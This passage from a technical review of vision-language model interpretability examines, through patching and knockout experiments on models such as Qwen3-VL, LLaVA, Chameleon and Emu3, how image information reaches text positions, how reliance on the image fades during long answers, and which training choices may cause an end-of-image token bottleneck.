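| Spatial relations | synthetic | 98% | 80% | 100% |
| | natural | 91% | 99% | 99% |
| Localization | synthetic | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | natural | 90% | 85% | 94% |

The same model therefore uses the direct route to recognize objects and the text-mediated route for spatial relations. Patching the 4B model one layer at a time gave results consistent with this. For object recognition, replacing the image tokens changed the answer even late in the network, while replacing the question tokens had no effect at any layer. For spatial relations, the influential positions were the image tokens in the early layers, the question tokens in the middle layers and the final token in the late layers.

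Rewording the questions made little difference. Where the question tokens had dominated with the original wording, at least 84% of the 4B model's answers still followed them across the paraphrases. In recognition, at least 95% followed the image tokens.

Localization results differ between the synthetic and natural pictures. Salazar and colleagues suggest that in a natural scene the model must first find the named object among others, which it doesn't need to do when the picture shows a single shape on a white background. That is plausible, but the contrast between the two sets may have more than one cause. For 184 of the 400 synthetic pictures, the 4B model's most probable word was "center", although the shape was never there. It scored 100% only because the scoring considered just "top", "bottom", "left" and "right". The natural pairs also differ only in left and right. LLaVA-1.5, however,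 used the text-mediated route for localization in both sets.

The form of the question also matters. Replacing the question tokens' states in the middle layers often changed the 4B model's answer in the recognition task when the prompt listed the possible answers, but never when the question was open. The list gives the model words to check against the picture. This is also the most likely reason that Zhang and colleagues found a text-mediated route while Neo and colleagues found a direct one.

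These results show which group of tokens has more influence on the answer when the two groups come from different images. In normal use, both come from the same image, so the less influential group may still contribute to the answer.

### Positions in words and in the background

Two other studies of spatial reasoning seem to disagree about the route visual information takes. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked questions such as "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?" about COCO photographs and their mirror images. Replacing the image tokens' internal states with those from the mirror image changed the answer only when done in early layers, while replacing the text tokens' states changed it in later layers. Replacing only the states of the words for the two objects changed it in a narrow band of middle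 layers. The dog's location thus seems to reach the answer through the word "dog" in the question.

Kang and colleagues then tried to isolate the part of a word's vector that encodes location. They placed objects in a 4 × 4 grid on random backgrounds and recorded the vector at the object's word for each cell. For an object o in cell (i, j), the location part is

Δ(i, j) = φ(o, i, j) − mean of φ(o) over all 16 cells

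where φ is the word's vector at a middle layer. Averaging Δ over many objects removes most of what is specific to dogs or bottles and leaves a "spatial ID" for each cell.

In 11 models, researchers added the spatial ID for the wrong side of the picture to the model's internal state for an object's word and subtracted the ID for the correct side. This reversed the model's preference between the two answers in a median of about 64% of cases, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length. In a further check on four models, the effect was strongest when the IDs were both taken from and added to object words. In the 7B Qwen model, this reversed 72% of preferences, compared with 6–48% when the words for left and right were the source, the destination or both.

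However, Kang and colleagues scaled each ID to five times the length of the word's own vector, which pushes that vector far outside its usual range. Even random vectors reversed more than a quarter of the answers. The swaps between mirror images are better evidence of normal use because every replacement vector comes from a real picture.

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, found that the image tokens matter until much later. They showed Qwen2-VL-7B three colored squares in a row and had it complete sentences such as "The color of the square to the left of the green square is". Suppose the squares are red, green and blue, so the answer is red. A second picture has different colors, and its question asks about the right-hand square, which is black. Cui and colleagues moved the final token's vector from the second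 run into the first:

| Layer of the patch | Answer | What the vector carried |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–19 | red | nothing that affected the answer |
| 20–22 | blue | the place of the square in the row |
| 23–27 | black | the color itself |

Blue is the color of the right-hand square in the *first* picture. So at layers 20 to 22, the final token's vector specifies which square to look up, and the model then gets the color from the first picture.

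Timing could also explain the final-token result from Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, which they attribute to visual information being spread over many image tokens. They patched the same model, Qwen2-VL-7B, at around layer 20 on average, just where the final token begins to matter in the squares task. Patching a few layers later might well have changed the model's answers.

Cui and colleagues also swapped the image tokens of the left and right squares. Replacing only the tokens that cover the squares had little effect. When they also replaced the strip of background around each square, at any layer up to about 24, the answer changed to the square on the other side. The vision encoder evidently records an object's place in the row across a strip of the picture, including empty background. Neo and colleagues found that an object's identity is mostly in the tokens at and next to it, so an experimenter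 who replaces only those tokens could miss the object's position.

To test whether the same signal matters in natural photographs, Cui and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict position from the image tokens, then added the classifiers' directions to every image token. This corrected 54% of Qwen2-VL-2B's mistakes on spatial questions about COCO pictures and 40% of Gemma-3-4B's, while random directions corrected 13% and 10%. These figures use the strength that worked best for each example, chosen after seeing the results. When the strength was chosen on other examples, the method corrected 22–38% of mistakes, compared with 0–19% for random directions. Each of these latter tests had only 21 to 41 examples.

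Salazar and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the different questions the two studies asked. Kang and colleagues asked for a relation between two objects that the question names, so the model can attach each object's location to the word for that object. Cui and colleagues asked for the color of an object that the question doesn't name directly, a task closer to recognition. Both studies trace the location back to the vision encoder, but they differ on whether the model moves it into a word before using it.

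### Routes held in reserve

To test whether the text-mediated route can work on its own, even if the model doesn't normally use it, Salazar and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-4B a picture of random noise and replaced the question tokens' internal states at every layer with those from a run on a real picture. The final token could then get the content of the real picture only from the question tokens.

| Task | Correct, synthetic | Correct, natural |
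| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognition | 100% | 82% |
| Spatial relations | 100% | 95% |
| Localization | 100% | 96% |

In recognition, the question tokens had no influence when the image tokens showed a different object. But the question tokens evidently held a usable copy of the object's identity, because the model could name the object from them when the image tokens held only noise. When a black or white picture replaced the noise, accuracy on natural recognition rose to 92%.

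The score for synthetic localization again depends on comparing only four direction words. The correct direction always ranked above the other three, but the model's most probable word was "center" in 399 of 400 cases, and the restoration score was only 0.08.

Since the question tokens hold this copy, blocking the direct route should reduce accuracy only slightly, even on tasks where the model normally uses that route. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when Salazar and colleagues blocked each set of edges at every layer.

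| Model and task | Image to final token | Image to question tokens | Question tokens to final token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, natural recognition | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, natural localization | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, synthetic relations | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, synthetic localization | −5.5 | −49.5 | −47.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, synthetic recognition | −0.5 | −75.5 | −16.5 |

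As with the synthetic shapes, blocking the direct route didn't lower Qwen's accuracy in natural recognition. Salazar and colleagues emphasize that the text-mediated route can serve as a fallback, but substitution seems to work in the other direction too. On synthetic relations, Qwen's answer followed the question tokens 98% of the time, yet blocking those tokens' access to the image lowered accuracy by only 10.5 points. Some other route must have made up for most of the loss.

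LLaVA's result for recognition doesn't fit this account. According to the patching test, LLaVA also recognizes objects through the direct route, which stayed open when Salazar and colleagues blocked the question tokens from attending to the image. Yet its accuracy fell from 100% to 24.5%, the same as its score without a picture. Either LLaVA depends on the question tokens in a way that the patching test missed, or the block disrupted how it processes the question. The evidence that different tasks use separate routes is therefore stronger for Qwen than for LLaVA.

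Similar backups exist in text-only models. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes one in GPT-2-small, in a task where the model must choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence. One attention head normally adds little to the preference for the correct name (+0.07), but its contribution rose to +0.21 when the experimenters removed the heads that usually produce this preference. Earlier research found that such backups compensate only partly, whereas Qwen3-VL-4B often kept its full accuracy. A knockout may itself strengthen the backup, because it shifts attention weight to the positions that stay readable.

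The language model can also supply information that the vision encoder didn't. Cui and colleagues removed the vision encoder's information about the squares' order by replacing each square's tokens with those of a square of the same color shown alone in the middle of a picture, and the background tokens with those of an empty picture. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 100% to 60%, still well above the 33% expected from guessing. Swapping only the tokens that cover the squares in layers 11 to 20 now changed the answer, so the language model had worked out an order of its own in those layers. Pixtral seems to rely on this second mechanism all the time, which may be why it got only 55–63% of these questions right even with intact image tokens.

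In *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) degraded pictures with blur, noise or low light until seven models gave wrong answers, then restored internal states from the clean picture. At any layer, an experimenter can put the degraded run's image-token states into the clean run, or the clean run's text-token states into the degraded run. If the text tokens include every position after the image, both operations combine degraded image tokens with clean text tokens, so everything after that layer is identical. The first is nonetheless usually described as testing whether the image tokens are necessary, and the second as testing whether the text tokens are sufficient.

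Suppose clean text tokens are enough for a correct answer from layer 10 on, and clean image tokens are enough up to layer 14. Between those layers, either group is enough alone, so degrading just one does no harm. Bhutani and colleagues call such a range the redundancy band. An experimenter who degraded one group at a time, and only inside the band, would conclude that the model needs neither.

They also found that probes and the logit lens could still read content from the image tokens at layers where restoring those tokens no longer corrected the answer. Therefore, neither readable content nor a knockout that does not hurt performance is reliable evidence of which route the model uses.

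### The end-of-image knockouts reconsidered

When a token is blocked, fallback routes can hide the model's dependence on it, so every knockout that did little or no damage needs to be re-examined. Chameleon's near-zero caption scores without the end-of-image token are still strong evidence that it depends on that token, because other routes didn't make up for the loss.

Emu3 may rely on its end-of-image token more than the knockout suggested. Blocking the token lowered the overlap with animal classes only from 0.35 to 0.24, but swapping it changed which animal the model favored in about 75% of cases. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but both results would make sense if Emu3 normally uses the token and can fall back on its image tokens.

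Blocking the text from attending to Chameleon's image tokens left the overlap unchanged, but that didn't prove that the model normally doesn't use them. The swap shows this for animal names, because the answers followed the end-of-image token even though the image tokens were available. No equivalent test covers captions, where blocking the image tokens lowered the scores considerably.

Given the failed swap, LLaVA probably doesn't normally use the end-of-image token to name animals. Its normal performance without the token couldn't establish this, because it might usually use the token but do equally well without it. For Janus, Pixtral and VILA-U, Serra and colleagues report knockouts but no swaps. A swap would be most interesting in Janus because its end-of-image token holds so much class information, although the model's failure to answer from that token alone suggests that it doesn't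 normally use the token much.

Salazar and colleagues also left this token untested in their patching experiments. They excluded the markers before and after the image from the image group, and the chat template from the question group, and never patched or blocked any of these positions. Their "direct route" therefore includes any route that avoids the words of the question. In recognition, the answer could pass from the image tokens to a template token and then to the final token. This is a real possibility, because Kim and colleagues found that LLaVA sends image information to the tokens that make up "ASSISTANT:".

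For recognition, Qwen3-VL is less likely to rely on an early summary in its end-of-image token, because replacing the image tokens late in the network still changed the answer. For spatial relations, the content could still go from the image tokens to the end-of-image token and then to the question tokens. The published patches can't distinguish this route from a direct transfer to the question tokens, because Bhutani and colleagues replaced the end-of-image token together with every other position after the image. Replacing Qwen3-VL's end-of-image token alone, layer by layer, as Serra and colleagues did with Chameleon's, would test for this route directly.

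## How the need for the image changes during long answers and conversations

Most routing experiments measure one predicted word or a short phrase. In a longer answer, the text the model has already written also carries visual information. Suppose a picture shows three cups and the user asks how many are red. Once the model has written "a red cup, a blue cup and another red cup", it can count from its own sentence, so blocking the image at that point may do no harm, although blocking it a few words earlier could make the answer wrong.

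The words a model has already written can carry visual information in two ways. The words state facts, which would be just as useful if someone else had typed them. The vectors at those positions may also hold details that the words don't mention, because each position could attend to the image when the model processed it.

### Cutting off the image partway through an answer

In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues studied this mainly in Qwen2.5-VL-32B. They blocked the answer's attention to the image tokens from a chosen step onward and kept every state the model had already computed.

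In one task, the model had to count the objects of a given color among six or seven shapes. When it gave only the final answer, blocking the answer's access to the image did not lower accuracy. Blocking the question tokens' access did, if the block began before about layer 44 of 64. The question tokens can evidently gather enough information from the image for a count, although the answer may still use the image directly when it has access.

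Step-by-step answers of up to 120 words differed from direct answers. On a set of 50 pictures, cutting off the image from the start lowered accuracy by 24 or 28 percentage points, depending on how the researchers batched the computation. A cut after 32 tokens lowered accuracy about two thirds as much as a cut after the first token, and a cut after 64 tokens had little effect. The same contrast appeared on TallyQA, a dataset of counting questions about photographs, but there a cut after 32 tokens already had little effect.

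When Osaka and colleagues kept the instruction to reason step by step but made the response open with "Answer:", the block did not lower accuracy, so the instruction itself doesn't explain the loss. The model could have answered correctly straight away. It probably lost accuracy because it went on to describe an image it could no longer access, and a model's own text can carry mistakes forward as well as facts. On TallyQA, the blocked step-by-step answers were even less accurate than ordinary direct ones.

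### Which words help

If written facts replace the image, supplying them in the prompt should also keep answers accurate when the image is blocked. Osaka and colleagues gave the model a description of every object's color, shape and location, but not the count. Blocking the image then left overall accuracy unchanged at every step they tested. The description did not protect accuracy when it omitted the colors, and neither did unrelated text of the same token length as the full description.

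A model's ability to count from a complete list is unsurprising. The two controls are more informative because they rule out the length of the added text as the explanation. On GQA photographs, the full description contained the answer, so the protection there shows little more than the model's ability to find an answer in text.

A second task put the information in an earlier turn of a conversation. The first question might ask which quadrant of the picture contains the only red triangle, and the second how many blue objects are in that quadrant. The researchers wrote three versions of the first reply themselves. One gave only the correct quadrant, one added the objects' colors and shapes, and one added just the shapes but was as long as the version with colors. Only the version with colors protected the second answer. An earlier answer can therefore be correct and still lack the information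 needed for the next question.

### The same words with different states behind them

In the version with only the quadrant, the second answer depended more on the image when the question tokens were blocked from reading the image. However, the block also changed what the model wrote. By token 64, some normal responses already included the colors needed for the count, while none of the responses with blocked question tokens did.

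To separate the effect of the words from the effect of the model's internal states, Osaka and colleagues replayed the first 64 tokens of each response twice, once with the question tokens able to read the image and once without. Each time, the model recomputed its states for the question and the 64 tokens, then generated the rest of the response freely. They blocked the image from token 65 onward and compared accuracy with a replay that had no such block.

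| Question tokens' access when the model first wrote the text | Their access during the replay | Accuracy without and with the later block | Loss in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open | Open | 87% → 81% | 6 |
| Open | Blocked | 80% → 66% | 14 |
| Blocked | Open | 83% → 67% | 16 |
| Blocked | Blocked | 69% → 33% | 36 |

The 64 tokens are identical within each pair of rows, so the visible words can't explain the difference in loss. The states computed while the model read the question must matter too, directly or through what it writes next. This fits the earlier evidence that question tokens can serve as a fallback route.

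The size of the effect is uncertain. The difference is 8 points in the first pair, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 15, and 20 points in the second, with an interval from 9 to 31. The 33% in the last row is no better than always giving the same number. In 43 of the 67 wrong answers in that condition, the model claimed that the object from the first question was the only one in its quadrant, so one recurring mistake accounts for part of the 36-point loss.

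### Before and after the model writes the colors

A block that starts at token 64 can come before the relevant facts in one response and after them in another, so Osaka and colleagues also timed the block by content. The early block began just before the model wrote the first color it needed, and the late block began once the text contained enough information to determine the count.

The early block lowered accuracy by 16.7 points and the late block by 0 points. When the question tokens had no access to the image, the early block lowered accuracy by 29.0 points and the late block by 1.4. The pattern was the same for pictures whose responses reached both stages.

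Blocking might do harm simply by disturbing the model, so Osaka and colleagues also replaced the image. Attention uses a key and a value for each earlier position, which the model stores to avoid recomputing them for every new word. At each of the two stages, the researchers replaced the image tokens' stored keys and values in all layers with those from a recolored picture that had a different correct count. They left the text states unchanged.

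The swap moved answers toward the count in the new picture when made before the model had written the colors, but not afterward. Recoloring an object in another quadrant, which leaves the count unchanged, lowered accuracy by only about 1 point. Putting back the original picture's keys and values reproduced the continuation exactly in all 59 cases checked. The shift is further evidence that the model's early sensitivity is to what the picture shows, because general disruption wouldn't favor one particular wrong number.

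The late stage also comes later in the answer, when the model may already have decided on a count. Comparing normal responses at the same position, token 64, helps a little with this. All 42 correct answers stayed correct after the block in the responses that had already stated enough, while the number correct fell from 27 to 23 in those that had stated nothing useful. But the pictures in the two groups may differ in difficulty, so writing the colors may not be what removes the need for the image.

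InternVL3-14B showed the same contrast between direct and step-by-step answers. Text that named the colors also protected it when it counted objects in a single turn and when the colors were in an earlier reply. In the two-turn task, the different descriptions in the prompt had less distinct effects. Blocking its question tokens increased the later loss only if the answer lost access right at the start. There are results for the replay, the content-timed blocks and the swap only for Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

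### Long chains of reasoning

The colored shapes need only a sentence or two of description. In *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis (2026) tracked attention while models reasoned step by step through longer problems. Attention to the image peaked early and then declined, while attention to the model's own earlier words grew.

They then deleted the stored keys and values of all image tokens after 20, 50, 100, 200 or 300 generated tokens, using 300 questions from each benchmark. Early deletion clearly lowered accuracy, but deletion after about 200 tokens had almost no effect. Some responses presumably end before that point, and if the averages include them, the effect of late deletion looks smaller than it is.

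A follow-up by Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, covered eight models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL-3.5 and Molmo2 families. Attention to the image again peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens, mainly in the middle layers. Deleting the image partway through the answer removed up to 59% of the prompt's tokens with very little loss of accuracy, while removing the image tokens from the later layers for the whole answer saved only 11%. Longer outputs also seem to need the image in more layers. In *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026), removing image tokens from an early layer onward did little harm to one-token answers but made captions worse.

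Deleting the image tokens leaves the vectors of the written words intact, and these may hold visual information. In *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed this possible source too. They cleared the stored states of QVQ-72B, a reasoning model, and had it continue from the text of its partial reasoning, without the image. They tested it on mathematical questions that it couldn't answer from the text alone. Removing the image early lowered accuracy by about 20 points. Removing it halfway through lowered accuracy only from 43.1% to 40.9%, so by then the words alone contained nearly everything the model still used.

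The text a model has already written can outweigh an image that is still available. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) let models reason about one picture, then substituted a similar one with a different correct answer. They added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the model's reasoning and let it continue. The largest Qwen3-VL reasoning model got 88.8% of the questions right when it saw only the second picture, but 34.1% after the substitution. It mostly kept to the answer for the first picture.

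When a user's message asked the same model to check the image again, accuracy recovered to 85.4%. The model could therefore still use the image late in the exchange, even though it made little use of it while continuing its own reasoning. Shi and colleagues found that the user's request raised attention to the image much more than the model's own remark did. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025), reinserting the image at regular intervals also raised attention to it, and accuracy was about 1.5% higher than with ordinary reasoning.

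### Later turns of a conversation

In a conversation, the next question may be about something nobody has mentioned. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seen, Said, or Forgotten?*, tested what remains available to the model then. For each of 80 pictures, they chose two facts, wrote an earlier reply that stated only one of them, and then asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B about each fact. They varied whether the model could read the image while processing the reply and whether it could read the image when answering the later question.

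The score is the model's preference for the correct answer over a wrong one, on a logarithmic scale, corrected with made-up words. Stating a fact raised the score by 3.87 when the image was no longer available. It also reduced the later benefit of having the image by 2.22, and the benefit fell for 79 of the 80 pictures.

Having access to the image while processing the reply didn't help the model with the unstated fact, and the estimated benefit was slightly negative (−0.18). The reply's vectors therefore held no reliable trace of a fact that its words left out. Both results also held in a second model, Idefics3-8B.

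This seems to conflict with the replay experiment, where states mattered even though the words were the same. The positions probably take up the image information that the current question calls for. Osaka and colleagues blocked the image while the model read the question it had to answer, whereas Chen and colleagues asked about the unstated fact only afterward. When Kaduri and colleagues reused the states from "describe the image" for new questions, those states also helped only modestly.

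Many later turns don't need the image. Chen and colleagues removed it after the first turn in 2,064 ten-turn conversations about photographs. On average the reference answers became less probable, but in a quarter of the conversations they became more probable. Questions about counts and colors depended on the image most. These figures probably understate the need for the image, because every conversation had a caption that stayed visible.

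Attention during the first question poorly predicted which image regions would be useful for later questions. In 200 of the conversations, regions that drew more attention tended to be slightly less useful later (a correlation of −0.10 in Qwen and −0.26 in Idefics3). Any method that saves memory by deleting the least attended image tokens may therefore discard something the user asks about next.

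How much a model like LLaVA or Qwen relies on distributed transfer thus changes during an answer or conversation. Early in an answer, the model may need many image tokens. Once the relevant facts are in the text, later positions can get them from there, and the model no longer needs the image tokens for that question. It needs them again for a new question about an unstated detail. This probably also helps explain why token position alone doesn't predict when the need fades. The need faded after 32 to 64 tokens in the counting tasks, after about 200 in the longer problems, and after up to half of QVQ's reasoning.

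### The missing test for single-token bottlenecks

None of these studies includes Chameleon or Emu3. Serra and colleagues blocked the end-of-image token for the whole output and swapped it only to predict a single word. With the token blocked throughout, the model has little chance to write correct facts that could take its place. Chameleon's near-zero caption scores therefore don't show whether the model still needs the token after the first few words.

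Blocking or swapping the end-of-image token partway through a long description would test this. If Chameleon has written "a brown dog on a sofa" and the experimenter inserts the token from a picture of a cat in a garden, the next sentence could continue with the dog or switch to the cat. Conversations would be a harder test, because the token's vectors are fixed before the user asks the first question. If those vectors leave out a detail and no earlier reply mentions it, a later answer could get it only from the ordinary image tokens, which Chameleon seems to use much less when generating text.

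## Why models differ: comparisons across training and architecture

Chameleon and Emu3 differ from LLaVA in several ways, so finding a bottleneck in them doesn't reveal its cause. Serra and colleagues began with the modality gap, because text positions might need a special channel to the image if image and text vectors occupy separate regions.

### Measuring the modality gap

They took 10,000 pictures from Flickr30k with their captions and ran each picture twice, once before its captions and once after them. At every layer, they kept the vector of a random text token from the first run and of a random image token from the second. Their first measure is cosine similarity:

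cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

It is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Their second measure, homogeneity, starts with an algorithm that groups the vectors into clusters around the densest regions of the space, without using the labels "image" and "text". It then measures how well the clusters separate the two kinds:

h = 1 − H(modality | cluster) / H(modality)

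H is entropy, here the uncertainty in bits about whether a vector comes from an image token or a text token. With equal numbers of both, H(modality) is 1 bit. If every cluster contains only one kind, knowing the cluster removes all the uncertainty and h is 1, whereas h is 0 if every cluster is an even mixture.

| Model | Cosine similarity, early layers | Cosine similarity, late layers | Homogeneity |
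| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chameleon-7B and 34B | below 0.1 | below 0.1 | 1 at every layer |
| Emu3 | about 0.2 | near 0, with a rise in the last layer | 1 at every layer |
| LLaVA-OneVision | about 0.2 | about 0.5 | from almost 1 to about 0.6 |

In Janus, Pixtral and VILA-U, as in LLaVA, the cosine similarity between image and text representations grows with depth, and the clusters are less homogeneous than in Chameleon and Emu3. Across all seven models, the ones with a lasting gap between image and text are the same ones that pass image information through a single end-of-image token.

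Unrelated directions usually have a cosine near 0. For two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, it typically differs from 0 by only about 0.016. A high cosine can be misleading, because vectors in a transformer often share a large component that carries no information about the input. Part of LLaVA's 0.5 could come from that component.

LLaVA's vectors are also more separated by kind than "mixed" suggests. Its homogeneity of 0.6 could mean that each cluster is about 92% one kind, or that 60% of the vectors are in pure clusters and the rest are in evenly mixed ones.

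Nor does a gap stop text from reading image tokens. Leaving aside normalization and position, the attention score between positions i and j is

score = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j / √d

where x_i and x_j are their residual-stream vectors and W_Q and W_K are learned matrices. These matrices can produce a high score for two vectors at right angles. The timing also counts against the gap as an obstacle. LLaVA-OneVision's image and text vectors are most alike in the last layers, but LLaVA-1.5 needs its image tokens mainly in layers 4 to 20 of 32. If the two models behave alike, the text reads the image tokens before the two kinds of vectors have mixed much.

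Whatever causes the bottleneck may therefore also cause the gap. It would be useful to measure whether the end-of-image token's vectors lie in the text region, the image region or between the two.

### Meaning at the input

Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (*Process then Retrieve*, 2026) looked for the gap's origins in PaliGemma-3B, PaliGemma2-10B and Qwen2-VL-2B. Like LLaVA, all three connect a vision encoder to a pretrained language model through an adapter. They propose that image tokens already carry their meaning when they enter the language model, while text tokens acquire theirs gradually, so the early layers mainly process text and the model retrieves visual information later.

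The team compared the inputs by examining the nearest neighbors of image patches and words before the first layer. The neighbors of a few hand-picked image patches, such as a blueberry or a dog's eye, were patches with related content. The neighbors of words such as "car" and "ocean" were mostly variants of the same word, not synonyms.

They also took PaliGemma-3B's vectors from layers 2–4 and inserted them at layers 15–17, near the end of its 18 layers. This barely changed the predictions when done to image tokens but changed them drastically when done to text tokens. The average KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, was 0.20 for image tokens and 34.23 for text tokens. Shanbhag and colleagues conclude that image representations hardly change across layers. However, most of the image information needed for the predictions may already have reached the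 text tokens by layer 15. Replacing the image vectors that late would then do little harm even if they had changed a great deal.

In another test, they replaced eight image tokens per picture with the vectors of similar words from the caption, and attention to those positions rose. They attribute the rise to the words needing more processing. A simpler explanation may be that attention heads often match repeated tokens, and these words also appear in the caption.

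The results on inputs are more useful than the account of attention for explaining why models differ, and they fit the overlap with animal classes that Serra and colleagues measured. When image tokens enter the language model, the overlap is already above 0.4 in LLaVA and Janus and above 0.2 in Pixtral. In Chameleon-7B, it starts near 0, reaches about 0.2 at layer 8 and falls below 0.1 from layer 15. Chameleon's transformer has to extract the class information that LLaVA's encoder extracts beforehand.

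Shanbhag and colleagues also describe a persistent gap in adapter-based models, a type of model in which other studies found distributed transfer. The existence of a gap therefore isn't enough to produce a bottleneck.

### Seven models and three possible causes

Chameleon and Emu3 differ from the other models in three ways: they generate images, they were trained from scratch without a pretrained language model, and their image codes aren't aligned with text. Serra and colleagues have raised each property as a possible cause.

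| Model | Generates images | Language model it started from | Encoder for reading images | Observed route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chameleon-7B | yes | none | VQ-GAN | bottleneck |
| Chameleon-34B | yes | none | VQ-GAN | bottleneck |
| Emu3 | yes | none | VQ-GAN | weaker bottleneck |
| LLaVA-OneVision | no | Qwen2-7B | SigLIP | distributed |
| Pixtral | no | Mistral Nemo 12B | Pixtral-ViT | distributed |
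| Janus | yes | DeepSeek-LLM-1.3B | SigLIP | distributed |
| VILA-U | yes | LLaMA-2-7B | discrete codes trained with SigLIP | distributed |

(The appendix by Serra and colleagues lists Janus's encoder as "VQ". Janus has separate encoders for the two jobs, and their main text gives SigLIP as the one for reading images.)

Training a model to generate images isn't enough to produce a bottleneck at the end-of-image token, because Janus and VILA-U both generate images and still pass visual information to text through many image tokens. VILA-U is the stronger counterexample because it uses discrete codes both to read images and to generate them. Janus generates discrete codes but reads images as SigLIP features, so in this respect it works much like LLaVA. VILA-U also shows that encoding images as discrete codes isn't enough to produce a bottleneck.

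Image output could still be necessary for transfer through a single end-of-image token. Both models without image output transfer visual information through many image tokens, but they also started from pretrained language models and don't use VQ-GAN codes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of image output.

The other two properties always occur together. Every model in the table that was trained from scratch uses VQ-GAN codes, and every model that started from a pretrained language model uses some other encoder. Either property could be responsible, or the bottleneck could require both. The two Chameleon models also come from the same developer and recipe, so the table has only two independent cases of a bottleneck. The transformer's depth and width don't explain the difference, because Chameleon-7B, Emu3 and VILA-U all have 32 layers with vectors of 4,096 numbers.

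Early versions of the paper by Serra and colleagues contrasted models that output images with models that output only text. Janus was an exception, and they suggested that a text-aligned encoder combined with a pretrained language model might be enough to suppress the bottleneck. In October 2025 they contrasted native with non-native models instead, and the later version also includes VILA-U. The new grouping fits all seven models, but they chose it after seeing most of the results, so the fit is weak evidence that the grouping identifies the cause.

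### Changing only the starting point

A better comparison would vary one property and hold the others fixed. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study from Meta, does this by varying how much text a model sees before multimodal training. The researchers first trained five models on 0, 200, 400, 600 or 800 billion tokens of pure text, then trained each on another 200 billion tokens, half text and half visual data. In one series, the visual task was captioning, and the researchers measured how much the text tokens attended to the image tokens.

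That attention was highest in the model with no text-only training and fell sharply as the text-only phase grew longer, especially in the middle and deep layers. One might expect the opposite if training from scratch alone led the text to rely on a single marker.

The study's default setup uses a frozen SigLIP-2 encoder for images, so it combines training from scratch with text-aligned image features, which none of the seven models does. But the study measures attention to all image tokens together, so it doesn't show how much the text attends to the end-of-image token or which tokens the answers depend on. The captioning series also didn't include image generation. The result makes training from scratch less plausible as a sufficient cause, but doesn't rule out that it contributes.

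The researchers also found that the image markers' input vectors were shorter after a longer text-only phase, which they interpret as weaker integration of vision. A simpler explanation may be weight decay, which was part of their training and gradually shrinks parameters. If it applied to these vectors, it would have shrunk them throughout the text-only phase, when the markers never appeared.

### How the end-of-image token could take over

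The pattern would make sense if image positions and the end-of-image position have different jobs during training. A model that learns to predict both kinds of token minimizes a loss of the form

L = −Σ_text log p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) − w Σ_image log p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎)

where w is the weight on image tokens. In LLaVA, w is 0. In Emu3's pretraining it is 0.5, which still gives the image a large influence. For a picture of 4,096 codes and a caption of 50 tokens, the image contributes 2,048 weighted predictions to the loss and the caption 50.

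When w is above 0, the model is trained to predict the next image code from the final vector at an image position. This prediction probably depends a good deal on local detail such as edges, color and texture. The middle layers may encode what the picture shows, because this helps with prediction, and later layers may then replace much of that content with details about the next patch. The rise and fall of class information in Chameleon's image tokens would fit this.

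The end-of-image token can attend to the whole picture and has no next image code to predict. When text follows, it has to help predict the first word. Later text tokens can also attend to it, so training can improve their predictions by improving the information it holds. In LLaVA, by contrast, only the text loss shapes the image positions, so they can keep content useful for text through all the layers.

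This is a hypothesis, and three observations complicate it:

- In Chameleon, every picture has 1,024 codes, so the last image token always comes just before the end-of-image token. Its prediction is trivial, and it too can attend to the whole picture. It should therefore be nearly as free to hold a summary. Chameleon-7B's captions do get worse without it, but it shows almost no class information.
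- VILA-U also learns to generate image codes but has no bottleneck. Either its text-aligned codes or its pretrained language model could prevent one, or its training may not have counted image predictions when text followed the picture.
- Emu3's bottleneck is weaker than Chameleon's. In Emu3's standard training format, the caption comes before the picture and only a marker for the end of the sequence follows it. Such examples give the end-of-image token no reason to summarize anything for later text. How often Chameleon's training put text after pictures would matter for this comparison.

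Three further models would distinguish between the explanations. A model trained from scratch to predict text-aligned image codes would test whether the bottleneck requires low-level codes. A pretrained language model trained further on VQ-GAN codes would test whether the bottleneck requires training from scratch. A model trained from scratch on VQ-GAN codes, but with a loss only on text, would test the proposed mechanism most directly, because if the bottleneck still appeared, predicting image codes couldn't be its cause.

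Some of the necessary models may already exist. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* includes a setup trained from scratch on codes from UniTok, a tokenizer designed for both understanding and generation. Running the end-of-image knockout on it would take much less compute than training a new model. Fine-tuning a model that already has a bottleneck is another way to test causes, because it can leave the image codes unchanged.

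### Emu3's training history

Emu3 is one of the two independent cases, so it matters whether it started from a pretrained language model. *UniG2U-Bench* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that both understand and generate images, lists LLaMA-2 as Emu3's backbone. If Emu3 had started from LLaMA-2's weights, it would combine VQ-GAN codes with a pretrained language model, whereas VQ-GAN codes otherwise always occur with a language model trained from scratch.

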